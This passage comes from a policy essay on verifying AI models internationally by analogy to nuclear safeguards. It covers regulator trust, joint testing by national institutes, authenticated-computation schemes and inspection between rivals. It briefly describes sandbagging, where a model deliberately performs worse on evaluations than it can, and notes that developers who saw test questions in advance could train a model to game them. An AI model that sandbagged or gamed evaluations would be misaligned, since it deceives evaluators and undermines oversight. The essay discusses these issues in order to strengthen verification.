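The last of these tests requires the agency to have its own findings. No international inspector has ever checked the work of an AI regulator, so nobody knows which regulators an agency could rely on. An agency that gave regulators lighter treatment from the start would have to judge them by their laws, budgets and staff, which are evidence of their capacity but not of how they perform in practice.

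Governments also have a conflict of interest. A government that believes it is in a race may not want its regulator to find a reason to stop its best company. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position at Apollo because it promoted the industry it supervised. The European Commission has an advantage because it answers to 27 governments. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission has no authority over models they do not release.

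Any AI regulator will also struggle to hire inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A regulator could borrow engineers from developers, as ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industry, but those engineers would return to companies that compete with the ones they had inspected.

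### Testing a model once

AI institutes could follow the IAEA and Euratom's rule of "one job, one person" when dividing the testing of a new model. Developers would probably welcome this, since they would not have to arrange access separately for each country. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to run at least one joint test.

Suppose the British institute asks a model 1,000 questions about making biological weapons, and the American institute wants to check the results. If someone has falsified 40 of the answers, rerunning 56 randomly chosen questions gives a 90% chance of including at least one whose answer was falsified. The American institute would have to choose the questions itself, after the British one had recorded its results.

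A mismatch would not prove dishonesty, however, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The developer must not see the questions in advance, or it could train the model to answer them safely. If both institutes used the same badly designed test, they could agree on the wrong result, as two inspectorates can when they share a faulty instrument.

The main difficulty is that the result of inspecting an AI model soon goes out of date. If two inspectors agree that a sealed container holds 10 kg of plutonium, it will still hold 10 kg next month, but a developer can train a model further or connect it to new software that lets it do more. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal further training but not the new software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection rules for chemical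 weapons have largely held since 1997.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which is called "sandbagging". Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems in evaluation. A second evaluator who reran the same questions might not notice it.

### Independent conclusions from authenticated data

The IAEA can use a camera that a Euratom inspector has handled if seals and codes show that nobody has altered the recording. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would do something similar for AI computations, so that a country could show it had followed a rule without handing over its models:

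1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the country's data centre.
2. As the computers there train or run a model, they produce short codes from the data. The codes do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The other side receives the codes.
3. The country sends the data in encrypted form to a second data centre on neutral territory, which both sides have also inspected.
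4. Computers there compare the data with the codes and run tests that the verifying side has kept secret.
5. Both sides see the results, and the computers delete the data.

This goes further than the compromise at Resende, where Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges but let inspectors see the pipes. The tests would use the actual data rather than an indirect sign such as electricity use. The verifying side would also reach its own conclusion instead of relying on a regulator's.

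But nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close, but they judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today and could be verified only after about five years of serious effort. The scheme also cannot by itself verify a computation that uses outside tools such as the internet. This gap is growing because companies now sell AI agents that carry out tasks online.

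Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. A Chinese verifier would have to be at least as wary of American-designed chips as the IAEA is of equipment it shares with a partner. Having engineers from both countries examine the chips together would help, but finding a hidden flaw in a modern processor is much harder than checking a seal.

Even a perfect system would cover only the data centres that a country had declared. Looking for others would require satellite images, electricity records and a right to visit suspicious buildings. The IAEA needed the Additional Protocol for the same reason.

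### Inspection by rivals

Brazil and Argentina inspect each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. These precedents would be a reason to prefer mutual inspection if the United States and China were the only parties to an AI agreement.

The missile inspectors watched trucks at the gate and didn't need to know much about how the factory worked. An AI inspector examining a training run might learn methods that took a company years to develop, and could use them in their own country. Belfield expects international rules to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. With so few companies, AI would be easier to monitor than an industry with thousands of firms, but one dishonest inspector could do far more damage.

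Belfield thinks an international agency would more likely consist of American allies and exclude China. He cites the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls, and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules, but it could not tell them what China, their main rival, was doing.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings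 Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

These contacts resemble the notes that Brazil and Argentina exchanged in the 1980s, years before either had a right to inspect the other. The two Koreas tried to start with intrusive inspections and never carried one out. The United States and China might do better to begin with visits to a few civilian data centres, where inspectors would count chips and check seals without looking at models. Harack and colleagues advise countries to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make the visits easier to accept.
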